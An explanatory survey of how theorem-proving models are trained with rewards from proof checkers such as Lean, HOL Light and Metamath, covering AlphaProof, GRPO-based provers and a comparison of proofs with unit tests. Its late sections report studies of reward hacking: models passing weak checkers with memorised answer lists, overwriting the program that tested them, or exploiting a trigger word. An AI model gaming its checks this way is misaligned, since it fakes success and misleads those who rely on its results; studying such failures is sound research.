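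The thesis also showed that definitional equality, as the theory defines it, is undecidable, which means no program can always determine whether two expressions are equal in this sense. This is because the theory allows recursion on proofs. Someone can assume, even falsely, that a search through the natural numbers ends, and ask whether its result equals 1. The rules let the checker continue the search for as long as the assumption permits. A program that could always answer such questions could also determine whether any given program stops, which is impossible.

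The kernel therefore tests a weaker relation. It may confirm that x equals y and that y equals z but fail to confirm that x equals z. If none of its methods shows that two expressions are equal, it reports that they are not, even though they may be equal in the theory. It also has time and depth limits in places, because some comparisons would take far too long or never end. Carneiro's checker stops after 1,000 nested calls of certain functions, which is enough for all of Mathlib.

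These gaps make little difference to people who write proofs. The mathematician Floris van Doorn wrote in Lean's Zulip chat (2019) that he had never seen the kernel reject a valid proof for this reason. A user who did could add detail, such as the intermediate step y. The Lean Language Reference reports no known case of endless evaluation except in code written to cause it. In practice, a check that seems to run forever is doing a slow calculation.

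In training, a model gets no reward for a correct proof that exceeds a limit, which slightly favours proofs that the kernel can check quickly. But a comparison that fails or runs out of time never counts as a success, so the kernel's incompleteness can't lead to a reward for a false theorem. When a proof uses only the three standard axioms, a false theorem could pass only if the rules are inconsistent or the software has a soundness bug.

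## 2019 to 2024: Provers trained on a proof checker's verdict, from HOList to AlphaProof

Several of the first large neural provers learned from checkers that do not treat a proof as a program. Google researchers used HOL Light in 2019, and OpenAI researchers used Metamath in 2020. Work with Lean began in 2021 and led to AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024.

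### HOL Light and Metamath

In *HOList*, Bansal, Loos and colleagues (2019) built a training environment on HOL Light, partly because of its large library, which includes the proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack balls. The environment contains 29,462 theorems.

Their prover, DeepHOL, works backwards from the theorem. At each goal, a neural network ranks 41 tactics and the earlier theorems each tactic might use. HOL Light applies the highest-ranked tactics and returns the subgoals that remain, and the search continues until no goals are left. The network can only choose from these lists, so it can't introduce a new formula.

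The researchers first trained networks to imitate human proofs. The best of these proved 32.65% of 3,225 theorems kept out of the training data. DeepHOL then attempted 2,000 random theorems from the training set in each round, and the steps of every successful proof became new training examples. This raised the result to 38.9%, even with a smaller network. HOL Light's own automatic prover proved 6.1%.

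HOL Light follows the LCF design and does not store proofs, so Bansal and colleagues had to record the proof steps themselves. They also wrote a program that turns the recorded steps into code that replays them in HOL Light, where the trusted core of about 400 lines checks them.

Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, used a language model instead of lists of options. Their system, GPT-f, writes each step as text. In Metamath, a step takes an earlier theorem and puts expressions in place of its variables so that its conclusion matches the goal. The theorem's assumptions become the new goals. For example:

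```
goal           3 + 2 = 5
theorem        if A = B and B = C, then A = C
substitution   A is 3 + 2,  B is 4 + 1,  C is 5
new goals      3 + 2 = 4 + 1   and   4 + 1 = 5
```

The goal determines A and C, but the model has to invent B. A mechanical search can hardly find such expressions, and Polu and Sutskever hoped that language models would be good at inventing them.

GPT-f proved 56.22% of about 1,000 held-out theorems, while the best earlier system had proved 21.16%. Part of the gain came from retraining the model on the results of its own searches, as judged by the checker. Two rounds of this raised its success rate on a similar set of theorems from 42.56% to 47.21%. GPT-f also found shorter proofs of known theorems, and the Metamath community accepted 23 of them into its library.

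### Learning from the inside of a Lean proof

A language model needs far more examples than the human-written tactic proofs in a library can supply. Han, Rute and colleagues (2021), in *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models*, found more examples in the proof terms that Lean builds from those tactics. Their method, PACT, removes a part of a proof term and trains the model to predict something about it. The proof of `chain` from the previous section would give these two exercises, among others:

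```
complete term            fun f g a => g (f a)
term with a gap          fun f g a => g ?
exercise 1               predict the missing part:  f a
exercise 2               predict its type:          B
```

In other exercises, the model predicts the next lemma to apply or names a theorem given its statement. Training on all the exercises together with the human tactics raised the success rate on 3,071 held-out theorems from 32% to 48%. To check whether the extra data had merely stopped the model from memorising the small set of tactic proofs, the researchers trained a model without it, using a standard technique against memorising instead. That model proved only 33.6% of the theorems, so the model trained on the exercises must have learned something useful from them.

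PACT trained a model to imitate existing proofs and used Lean's verdict only to evaluate it, not as a reward. Han and colleagues warned that a fixed collection of theorems would eventually stop providing useful training examples, with or without rewards.

### Expert iteration

Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, trained a Lean prover with a method called expert iteration. It is a loop:

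1. Attempt. The model searches for a proof of each statement in a collection.
2. Keep what the checker accepts. The steps of the successful proofs go into the training data.
3. Retrain. The researchers train the original model again, on the human proofs and all the accepted proofs so far.
4. Repeat with the new model, which can now prove some statements that were too hard before.

The statements don't need known proofs, but some must be easy enough for the current model to prove. A program that learns Go by playing against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, but a prover has no opponent, so the researchers have to supply problems of varied difficulty.

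To test this, Polu and colleagues generated 5,600 inequalities at seven levels of difficulty, without proofs. They gave the model proofs of only 100 easy ones. With retraining, it eventually proved 6 of the 800 inequalities at the hardest level, while a model that kept searching without retraining proved none.

The loop also helped on theorems that already had human proofs. Over eight rounds, the model went from proving 67.8% of Mathlib's training theorems to proving 76.0%, and the average length of its proofs fell from 4.8 steps to 4.0. By the end, the model's own searches had produced more than 90% of its training data.

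The researchers also translated 327 textbook and competition problems into Lean by hand and added them to the loop. With eight attempts per problem, the model then solved 34.5% of the test half of miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition problems, compared with 29.2% for an earlier model. With 64 attempts, it solved 36.6%. The training took the equivalent of about 2,000 days on one A100 graphics processor. The model could rarely put together more than two or three difficult steps, and most Olympiad problems require more.

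### HyperTree Proof Search

In *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022), Lample, Lachaux and colleagues applied one method to both Metamath and Lean. Their search estimates how likely each goal is to be provable. If a tactic splits a goal into several subgoals, all of them need proofs, so the search multiplies their estimates. For example, if two subgoals have estimates of 0.9 and 0.5, the original goal gets an estimate of 0.45 through that tactic.

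Multiplying assumes that the subgoals are independent, which isn't always true in Lean. To prove that there exists a k with 6 = 2 × k, a tactic can postpone the choice of k. This leaves two goals, to supply k and to prove 6 = 2 × k. Choosing 4 for k makes the second goal impossible to prove. Lample and colleagues therefore separated goals only if they did not share an unfilled gap, such as k. *Nazrin* (2026), which describes a later prover for Lean, calls this interference between goals "metavariable coupling".

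Their model also trained continuously during the searches, instead of waiting for the end of a round. On Metamath, this raised the success rate from 65.4% to 82.6%. The model had practised on the same statements, though without seeing their proofs, so the higher figure does not measure performance on unseen theorems. In Lean, the system proved 42% of the 327 problems that Polu and colleagues had translated, compared with 31% before.

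### Does a reward need the correspondence?

HOL Light and Metamath don't rely on the Curry-Howard correspondence, but rewards from each system's checker still improved a prover. Like Lean's checker, theirs apply a mechanical test with a definite result. Metamath's checker doesn't need to evaluate anything. Lean can prove 3 + 2 = 5 by `rfl` because its kernel does the addition, while Metamath needs an explicit step for each substitution.

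Dafny is a programming language whose verifier passes routine logic to automated solvers. More recently, Tan (2026) used this verifier's verdicts as rewards in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*. After Tan removed tasks whose specifications the model could exploit, training raised the share of verified programs from 9.7% to 31.1%.

Many researchers moved to Lean, but the reasons Polu and colleagues gave for the move don't suggest that its logic makes for better rewards. They cited Lean's powerful tactics, its active community and its shorter proofs, which are typically a tenth as long as Metamath's. The correspondence doesn't explain the shorter proofs, because HOL Light isn't based on it and is about as concise as Coq and Lean. Polu and Sutskever estimated that formalising a text makes it 10 to 20 times longer in Metamath, but only 1 to 3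 times longer in Coq, HOL Light or Lean.

None of these studies trained the same model on the same theorems in both kinds of system. Lample and colleagues came closest, but they took their Metamath theorems from a library and most of their Lean problems from competitions. So the results do not show how much the correspondence might help.

The Curry-Howard correspondence makes some parts of training more convenient. Because Lean stores proof terms, researchers don't have to record and replay proofs as they did with HOL Light, although Metamath's stored proofs have the same advantage.

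Proof terms also make it easy to check an unfinished proof. In the proof of `chain`, the tactic `apply g` fills the goal C with `g ?`, where the gap has type B. Lean's kernel can't check a term with a gap. Lample and colleagues therefore replaced each gap with the input of a function, which here would give:

```
fun x => g x  :  B → C
```

This is a complete program that the kernel can check. It turns any proof of B into a proof of C, which is what the tactic was supposed to achieve. Lample and colleagues ran this check after every tactic, because Lean's tactics sometimes build incorrect terms. In an LCF system, the type of an unfinished proof doesn't include B or C, so type checking could not perform this test.

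The clearest benefit is the additional training data that PACT extracted from proof terms. But Metamath can supply some of the same training tasks, since GPT-f predicted the next lemma in Metamath proofs.

Finally, proofs in Lean resemble code, and language models are trained on a great deal of it. But training on code also helped GPT-f, even though Metamath proofs are not programs. A model trained only on Metamath proofs and similar synthetic ones proved 31.58% of the theorems. Training on ordinary web text first raised this to 39.61%, and adding code raised it to 41.55%. A mixture of code, mathematical papers and online answers to mathematical questions did slightly better, at 42.56%.

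### AlphaProof: states, tactics and rewards

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024. AlphaProof's design follows that of AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself.

Reinforcement learning needs a situation, a choice of actions and a reward. In AlphaProof, the situation is Lean's proof state, text that lists the current assumptions and the goals still to prove. An action is one tactic, also written as text. In a proof of Euclid's theorem, for instance, one action defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. Lean adds p to the proof state, so the next tactic can use it.

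Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score better. The return is the total reward from a given state to the end of the proof. If a tactic splits the goal into several subgoals, AlphaProof counts only the one with the lowest return, which is the longest branch. Suppose one tactic splits a goal into two subgoals, which then take 3 and 5 tactics:

```
with the minimum    −1 + min(−3, −5)    =  −6
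with the sum        −1 + (−3) + (−5)    =  −9
```

Hubert and colleagues chose the minimum over the more obvious sum, which counts all nine tactics, because the minimum encourages the prover to split a problem evenly. If another split led to two branches of 4 tactics each, the sum would still be −9, but the minimum would improve from −6 to −5.

The reward of −1 is the same for useful and useless tactics, so the prover can't learn from it which proofs are correct. That information comes from Lean's verdict. An attempt ends when Lean accepts a complete proof or the computing budget runs out, and only accepted proofs go into the training data, as in expert iteration. The neural network learns from these proofs to predict the tactic used in each state and the return from that state, which lets it estimate how many steps remain.

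### How AlphaProof searches

The network has 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training changes. When the search first reaches a state, the network proposes six tactics and estimates the number of steps left. Lean tries the tactics and discards any that fail. To decide which tactic to explore further, the search gives each one a score:

```
score  =  0.99^(T − 1)  +  c × p × √N / (n + 1)
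```

T is the estimated number of steps left. The first term is 1 if one step remains and about 0.95 if six remain, so it favours tactics that seem close to a proof. The second term favours tactics the search has rarely tried. N is the number of times the search has chosen a tactic at this state, n is the number of times it chose this one, c is a factor that grows slowly with N, and p is a weight based on the probability the network gave the tactic.

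The probabilities the network assigns to tactics have little influence on p. With the settings in the supplement by Hubert and colleagues, a tactic with 50 times the probability of another gets only about 2% more weight. The network guides the search mainly by proposing tactics and estimating how many steps are left.

When a state has several subgoals, the search favours the one that looks hardest, because proving an easy one would be wasted effort if the hard one were impossible. To work on one subgoal alone, the software temporarily fills the others with a special axiom, much like `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

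This makes a final check essential, because a proof that still contained the temporary axiom would not establish the theorem. The standard Lean program checks the complete proof again, and another command confirms that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

### Eighty million problems, many of them mistranslated

The network first trained on about 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) of code and mathematics. It then learned to imitate human proofs, using about 300,000 pairs from Mathlib, each consisting of a proof state and the tactic a person chose there.

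The main phase needed many more problems than people had written in Lean. Hubert and colleagues used a version of Google's Gemini language model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into Lean, a process called autoformalization. The model produced several versions of each problem, and the final collection contained about 80 million formal statements.

To improve the translator, the researchers compared its output with translations by experts. They had AlphaProof try to prove that the two statements, treated as types, were equal. Propositional extensionality reduces this to proving that each statement implies the other. The test can give false positives, because any two true statements imply each other. The researchers gave AlphaProof little compute for this, which makes it harder to pass the test by proving two difficult statements separately.

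Even so, the translator's first answer was correct only 60% of the time on 50 Olympiad problems. A mistranslated problem can still be useful for training, because the prover is rewarded for proving the formal statement, whether or not it matches the original problem.

For example, suppose the original problem is to show that (a − b) + b = a for all integers a and b. The translator mistakenly uses natural numbers, for which Lean defines 1 − 2 as 0. The formal statement is now false, since a = 1 and b = 2 give 2 instead of 1. But AlphaProof can prove its negation by trying small numbers. Lean accepts that proof, and the network learns something about finding counterexamples. If the reward depended on matching the answer to the original problem, AlphaProof would be penalized for a correct result because of the mistranslation.

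AlphaProof can therefore attempt statements whose truth is unknown. For each attempt, it picks at random, with equal probability, whether to look for a proof or a disproof. Some mistranslated statements are so easy to prove that they add little to training, such as those with contradictory assumptions, from which anything follows. After AlphaProof proves a statement 12 times in a row, the statement's selection weight falls to a thousandth of its normal value. Statements it has disproved are not selected again.

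A mistranslation is harmless here because nobody claims that AlphaProof has solved the original problem. It becomes serious when someone publishes a formal proof as the solution to a known problem, as a later section describes.

The main training phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days. Producing the translations took about 100,000 TPU-days, and the earlier training to imitate the human proofs took about 10.

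### Training on a single problem

When an ordinary search fails, AlphaProof can train further on the problem itself. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible lemmas, and simpler automatic changes to the statement bring the total to hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof then practises on the variants and the original problem, as in the main training phase.

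The table shows the share of problems solved with different amounts of computation. The Olympiad set contains 258 past problems, none of them in geometry, and the Putnam set contains 189 problems from an American competition for undergraduates.

| Average computing per problem | miniF2F test | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes, search only | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours, search only | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
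| 50 TPU-days, with training on variants | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with training on variants | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Before AlphaProof, HyperTree Proof Search had solved 41.0% of the miniF2F test problems. That figure is not exactly comparable with AlphaProof's, because Hubert and colleagues first corrected errors in the benchmark, including some false statements. With the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the Olympiad problems in number theory but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangements.

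The proofs can be very hard to read. In one Putnam solution in the supplement, AlphaProof names variables `and` and `and'`. The reward depends on the number of tactics and Lean's verdict, so readability doesn't affect it.

### The 2024 Olympiad

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, two in algebra and one in number theory. They included the hardest problem of the year, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof did not solve either of the two combinatorics problems. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem.

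The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave all four solutions full points. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the total of 28 was one point short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. The contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, while AlphaProof trained for two to three days on each problem it solved.

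Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. One of the combinatorics problems was so hard to state formally that their attempts on the first day failed. In a separate experiment, the automatic translator correctly translated all three problems that AlphaProof solved.

These three problems required an answer as well as a proof, for example all numbers with some property. AlphaProof used proofs only to certify answers that Gemini had guessed, not to compute answers by running the proofs. Gemini generated 500 candidates for each problem, and AlphaProof tried to disprove them. In short searches, it eliminated 99% of the wrong answers for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest. It then looked for full proofs of the promising answers that remained.

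## 2024 to 2026: Accepted proofs as a training reward, compared with unit tests

AlphaProof builds a proof one tactic at a time. Many later provers are language models that write a whole proof as text before submitting it to Lean. Developers can train these models with the methods they already use for code, but reward proofs that Lean accepts instead of programs that pass unit tests.

### One round of training

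1. The developers pick a theorem statement.
2. The model writes several attempts at a proof, often after a long stretch of reasoning in ordinary language.
3. Lean checks each attempt. The reward is 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 otherwise.
4. The training procedure compares the rewards and adjusts the model.

For the last step, many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It computes an advantage for each attempt, which measures how much better or worse the attempt did than the rest of its group:

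```
advantage  =  (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group
```

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and Lean accepts two.

```
mean                  2/8                    =   0.25
standard deviation    √(0.25 × 0.75)         =   0.433
accepted proof        (1 − 0.25) / 0.433     =  +1.73
rejected proof        (0 − 0.25) / 0.433     =  −0.58
```

The procedure then makes every token of the two accepted proofs more likely and every token of the six rejected ones less likely. It limits how much one update can change the model, and usually penalizes the model for drifting too far from where it started training. GRPO therefore learns from failed proofs too, whereas expert iteration, described in the previous section, learns only from successful ones.

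An accepted proof counts for more in training when few attempts succeed. If Lean accepts one of eight attempts, that attempt has an advantage of +2.65. If Lean accepts seven of the eight, each accepted attempt has an advantage of only +0.38.

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the theorem. This is a serious problem for hard theorems, because a model that proves a theorem in 1% of its attempts will fail all eight about 92% of the time. With 32 attempts, it will still fail them all about 72% of the time.

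### Provers that write whole proofs

Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024) dealt with this in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* by choosing theorems of moderate difficulty. They kept about 4,500 that their model could sometimes prove, and sampled 32 attempts for each. Imitating existing proofs had already raised the model's score on miniF2F, the benchmark of competition problems, from 29.7% to 50.4% with 128 attempts per problem. Training with Lean's verdict as the reward raised it to 51.6%. Many of the imitated proofs were machine-written ones that Lean had accepted, so Lean's checks had helped to train the model before they were used as a reward.

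*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) used a large general-purpose model to break hard theorems into steps. The model wrote a proof sketch in Lean with `sorry` in place of each step's proof, and a smaller prover tried to fill the gaps. When it filled all of them, the pieces formed a complete proof. The researchers trained the final model on a few hundred such proofs, together with the larger model's reasoning, before starting GRPO. Early in GRPO, they also penalised proofs that left out the planned steps, so the reward did not depend only on whether Lean accepted the proof.

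Kimina-Prover's developers, working in the same period, produced its reasoning examples in the opposite order. According to Ren and colleagues, they started with complete formal proofs and had a general-purpose model reconstruct the reasoning that might have led to them.

In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained only on theorems that the model proved in some attempts but in no more than 75% of them. They also left out the division by the standard deviation, which would make the advantages in the example +0.75 and −0.25. In half of the exercises, the model had to repair a failed proof using Lean's error messages. Failed proofs could also supply new exercises, because one of Lean's tactics turns an unsolved goal into a separate theorem, which is often easier than the original. Since that goal may be false, the researchers also added its negation.

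ByteDance's *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes a model that states and proves lemmas before it attempts the main theorem. If the main proof fails, later attempts can still use the lemmas that Lean accepted. For the hardest problems, the system proposes about 5,000 conjectures, tries to prove or disprove each one, and collects thousands of proved facts over several days.

Its successor, *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), can submit one lemma at a time, search Mathlib and run Python programs while it works. The reward is +1 for an accepted proof and −1 otherwise. These rewards would give the same advantages in GRPO as 1 and 0, because GRPO removes the difference in scale. Over more than 1,000 training steps, the share of successful attempts on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, and the average number of calls to Lean and the other tools fell from about 15 to 10.

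The newest systems solve all 672 problems in PutnamBench, the benchmark of undergraduate competition problems. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* had done so by 25 August 2026, at an average cost of about $74 per problem. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists four other systems with the same score, one of them based on the general-purpose model DeepSeek V4. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) describes another of the four.

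Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) describes a cheaper open model that comes close. The model was trained with Lean's feedback to prove or disprove statements, and it solves 587 of the problems for about $4 each. Mistral AI estimates that Seed-Prover 1.5 costs at least $300 per problem. Leanstral's score depends heavily on how much text it may write in each attempt. It solves 44 problems with a limit of 50,000 tokens, 493 with 1 million and 587 with 4 million.

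| System | Date | miniF2F test | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | August 2024 | 63.5% | not reported |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | April 2025 | 88.9% | 49 of 658 |
| Kimina-Prover 70B | 2025 | 92.2% | not reported |
| Seed-Prover | July 2025 | nearly all | 331 of 660 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 32B | August 2025 | 92.6% | 86 of 644 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | December 2025 | not reported | 88% of 660 |
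| Leanstral 1.5 | July 2026 | 100% | 587 of 672 |
| Aleph Prover | August 2026 | not reported | 672 of 672 |

The scores come from very different amounts of computation. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, for example, scored 82.4% with 32 attempts per problem and 88.9% with 8,192. Its PutnamBench count also included some false successes, which are described in the next section.

New competitions test provers on problems that cannot have been in their training data. Seed-Prover 1.5 proved 11 of the 12 problems from the December 2025 Putnam Competition within nine hours. According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), AxiomProver proved all 12, eight of them within the time allowed for the exam. Axiom's prover also leads Lean's public leaderboard of hard formalization problems, with 264 solved.

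### Does the reward teach new proofs?

Training with GRPO may only make a model more consistent at proofs it could already find. Xin and colleagues found that GRPO improved their results at every number of attempts they tried, and concluded that the model's underlying ability had grown. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) started from the same model but found that the trained model did better than the original with a few attempts per problem and worse with many.

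An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose training raises the success rate per attempt from 50% to 90% on an easy theorem, but lowers it from 2% to 0.5% on a hard one. With one attempt at each theorem, the average success rate rises from 26% to about 45%. With 100 attempts at each, the model is almost certain to prove the easy theorem with or without the training, but its chance of proving the hard one falls from 87% to 39%.

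Lin and colleagues saw the same pattern late in training. To counter it, they averaged the trained model's weights with those of the model they had started from, which restored some of the variety in its proofs.

Some general-purpose models now do well without special training on proofs. *VERITAS* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, with a search guided by Lean's feedback, proves 86.9% of miniF2F, close to DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 88.9%. The comparison is rough because the methods and amounts of computation differ, and it doesn't show how much formal mathematics was in the general-purpose model's training data.

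### Credit for single tactics

With a reward of 1 or 0, a proof with one wrong line scores the same as nonsense. Lean also reports where a proof goes wrong, and Kim and Yun (2026) used this information in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*. *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving* (2025) had already used Lean's feedback on each step in training.

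Kim and Yun give each tactic a reward of its own:

- If Lean accepts the whole proof, every tactic gets 1.
- If Lean rejects the proof, each tactic before the first error gets −0.05.
- The tactic with the first error and all tactics after it get −0.10.

They call the last rule first-error propagation. A model writes a proof from beginning to end, so everything after an error builds on a proof state that was never reached.

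The training method subtracts a baseline, the share of the group's attempts that Lean accepted, from each reward. A failed attempt therefore receives a larger penalty on an easy theorem than on a hard one.

For example, suppose the group consists of eight attempts to prove the theorem `chain` from the section on Lean, and one of the six rejected attempts uses `apply f` before `apply g`. The baseline is 0.25.

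| Tactic | Lean's report | Reward | Reward minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| `intro f`, `intro g`, `intro a` | no error | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| `apply f` | first error | −0.10 | −0.35 |
| `apply g`, `exact a` | after the error | −0.10 | −0.35 |

Kim and Yun add the last column to the ordinary GRPO advantage only at the first token of each tactic. That token is usually part of the tactic's name, such as `apply`, and largely determines the kind of step. The ordinary advantage for this proof is −0.58, so the first token gets −0.88 in `intro f` and −0.93 in `apply f`. In an accepted proof, the first token of each tactic gets 1.73 + 0.75 = 2.48.

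This also gives a weak signal when every attempt fails. When that happens, the ordinary advantages and the baseline are zero, so the tactics before the error get −0.05 and the rest get −0.10. The model learns to avoid the faulty tactics more strongly than the sound ones. If every attempt succeeds, the tactic rewards also cancel out, since 1 − 1 = 0.

With 64 attempts per problem, the method raised one prover's miniF2F score from 56.7% to 59.2%, while GRPO with the usual reward gained 1.2 points. Tactic rewards alone gained almost nothing. Each part of the design appeared to help. The score fell to 58.2% without first-error propagation, to 57.4% without the baseline, and to 57.8% when all of a tactic's tokens received the credit instead of only the first.

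These differences are small, since 2.5 points on a 244-problem test is about six problems. On ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate theorems, the same prover improved from 17.2% to 18.6% with 32 attempts but did not improve with 64. A second prover gained only 0.6 points on miniF2F with 64 attempts. Kim and Yun also report that the best values for the two penalties vary somewhat between models. They tested only models that write proofs without long reasoning.

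They describe the tactic rewards as grounded in type theory, because a tactic passes only if the piece of proof it builds has the right type. But a tactic that passes may still not help complete the proof, which is one reason to give it a small penalty rather than a positive reward. HOL Light doesn't treat proofs as programs, but it also reports whether each tactic succeeds, so a prover for HOL Light could use similar rewards.

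### Proofs compared with unit tests

A program that takes a 32-bit integer has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, so 1,000 unit tests cover about 0.00002% of them. A proof of correctness can cover every input, and the checker doesn't have to run the program on any of them.

No one could prove that the faulty Fibonacci function from the first section is correct for every input, because it returns 2 instead of 1 for input 2.

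Mistral AI gives an example from a real library written in Rust, where a function adds 1 to a 64-bit number. For the largest possible input, the result doesn't fit into 64 bits, so the program either crashes or silently computes a wrong value. A thousand random tests would have about one chance in 18 quadrillion of including that input. Mistral AI considers this the kind of case that testing usually misses, though a careful programmer might test the largest value on purpose. Leanstral found the error when it failed to prove the function correct and then proved it incorrect.

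| | Unit tests | A proof of a "for all" statement |
|---|---|---|
| What the computer does | runs the program | type-checks the proof |
| Which inputs it covers | those in the tests | all inputs that the statement mentions |
| What a pass establishes | the outputs were right on those inputs | the program meets the formal specification |
| What a failure establishes | the program is wrong, if the test is right | this proof doesn't work |
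| What someone must write | example inputs and outputs | a specification, and then a proof |
| What one has to trust | the tests and the software that runs them | the specification, the checker, and any translation of the program |

A failed test is more informative than a rejected proof because it identifies an input on which the program went wrong. A rejected proof may be a bad argument for a true statement, so a correct program may go unrewarded because the model couldn't prove it correct. To establish that a program is wrong, the model has to prove the negation of the correctness statement, as Leanstral did.

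Tests can also run the actual program. Lean can't check a Rust program directly, so another tool first translates it into Lean, and if the translation is wrong, the proof may not apply to the original code.

Both methods depend on a correct specification of the intended behaviour. Leanstral wrote its own specifications by inferring what the programmers had intended. Across 57 collections of code, it reported 47 violated properties, but only 11 pointed to bugs. Many of the others may have been properties the programmers never intended.

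Tests can help catch wrong specifications. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports proofs for 1,007 programming problems, with 1,325 theorems. Before relying on their formal specifications, the developers ran them against the benchmark's test suites, and reviewed the specifications where no tests applied. The tests could show that a specification disagreed with a known example. The proofs then established that each program met its specification on every input.

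### How models exploit weak checkers

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in verifiable rewards. For code, the most common problem is tests that accept wrong programs. For example, when Liu and colleagues used 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a widely used set of programming tasks, models' measured success rates fell by up to 28.9%. In a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, Rajan (2026) found that 28.5% had a patch that passes the tests but is known to be wrong.

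These figures show that errors exist, but not that training leads models to exploit them. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, tested this with puzzles about trains. The model sees descriptions of several trains, together with the direction of each, and has to find a general rule:

```
facts     train0 has a red car; train1 has a blue car
labels    train0 goes east; train1 goes west

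rule      a train goes east if it has a red car
list      train0 goes east; train1 goes west
```

A checker that only compares the resulting labels accepts both answers, although the list contains no rule. The list resembles a function that stores the expected outputs of its unit tests. To tell the two answers apart, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and checked the answers again. The rule still works, but the list fails because it uses the old names.

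Models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5, sometimes gave lists, while the other models never did. GPT-5-mini gave none at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at the highest. Some answers contained the list inside what looked like a rule.

The models in this comparison differ in many other ways, so Helff and colleagues trained two identical models with different checkers. The model whose checker compared only labels increasingly earned rewards for answers that failed after renaming. This hardly happened with the checker that renamed the trains. All the puzzles came from one benchmark, but the experiment isolates the checker as the cause.

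A Lean proof of a statement about all trains must work for any train, so it could not consist of such a list. A theorem about only train0 and train1 would have the same weakness as the label checker.

Weak tests don't always lead to exploitation. In a study by Khalifa and colleagues, models could overwrite the program that tested them, but only two of eight learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. Zhang (2026) trained a model on programming tasks with inadequate tests. The tests inflated the measured reward, but accuracy on separate tasks stayed the same, and the model did not grow more dependent on the faulty tests over 800 training steps.

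*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) suggests looking for a checker's errors before training begins. In one experiment, a deliberately weak code checker ran only the visible tests and also accepted programs that just printed the expected text. It accepted all 16 wrong programs in a small sample. A stricter version with hidden tests rejected all 16 and still accepted the four correct ones. Ray used simple search methods instead of training language models, so the results show how easy a checker's errors are to find, not how often a model would find them.

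### Random errors and learnable errors

A checker can accept wrong answers or reject right ones. Gupta and Joshi combine the two error rates in a single number:

```
J  =  1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)
```

J is the average reward for a right answer minus the average reward for a wrong one. If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, the averages are 0.8 and 0.1, so J is 0.7. As long as J is positive and the errors are random, the errors mainly slow learning.

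Some models tolerate many random errors in their rewards. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which reduced J to 0.2. Their model still reached 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. Another model stopped working properly when they reversed 30%.

Errors that a model can trigger are much more dangerous. Egashira and colleagues built a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python". Training against it reduced accuracy on arithmetic tasks to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. The GRPO formula helps explain the drop. If one of eight attempts is a wrong answer containing the word, and the checker rejects the other seven, the wrong answer gets an advantage of +2.65. The model then produces the word more often and earns more rewards without solving the tasks.

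Lean's kernel should make almost no errors of this kind about the formal statement, unless it has a soundness bug. Some correct proofs get no reward because checking them exceeds the time limit, and Kim and Yun got their worst results with a limit of five seconds. Limits of 10 or 15 seconds sometimes worked better than 30, perhaps because they favoured short, simple proofs. A model can still exploit a formal statement that doesn't mean what its author intended, which the next section covers.

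### Matching answers and grading informal proofs

Most mathematical training doesn't use Lean. For problems with a short answer, developers usually compare the model's answer with a stored one, which doesn't require a formal statement of the problem.

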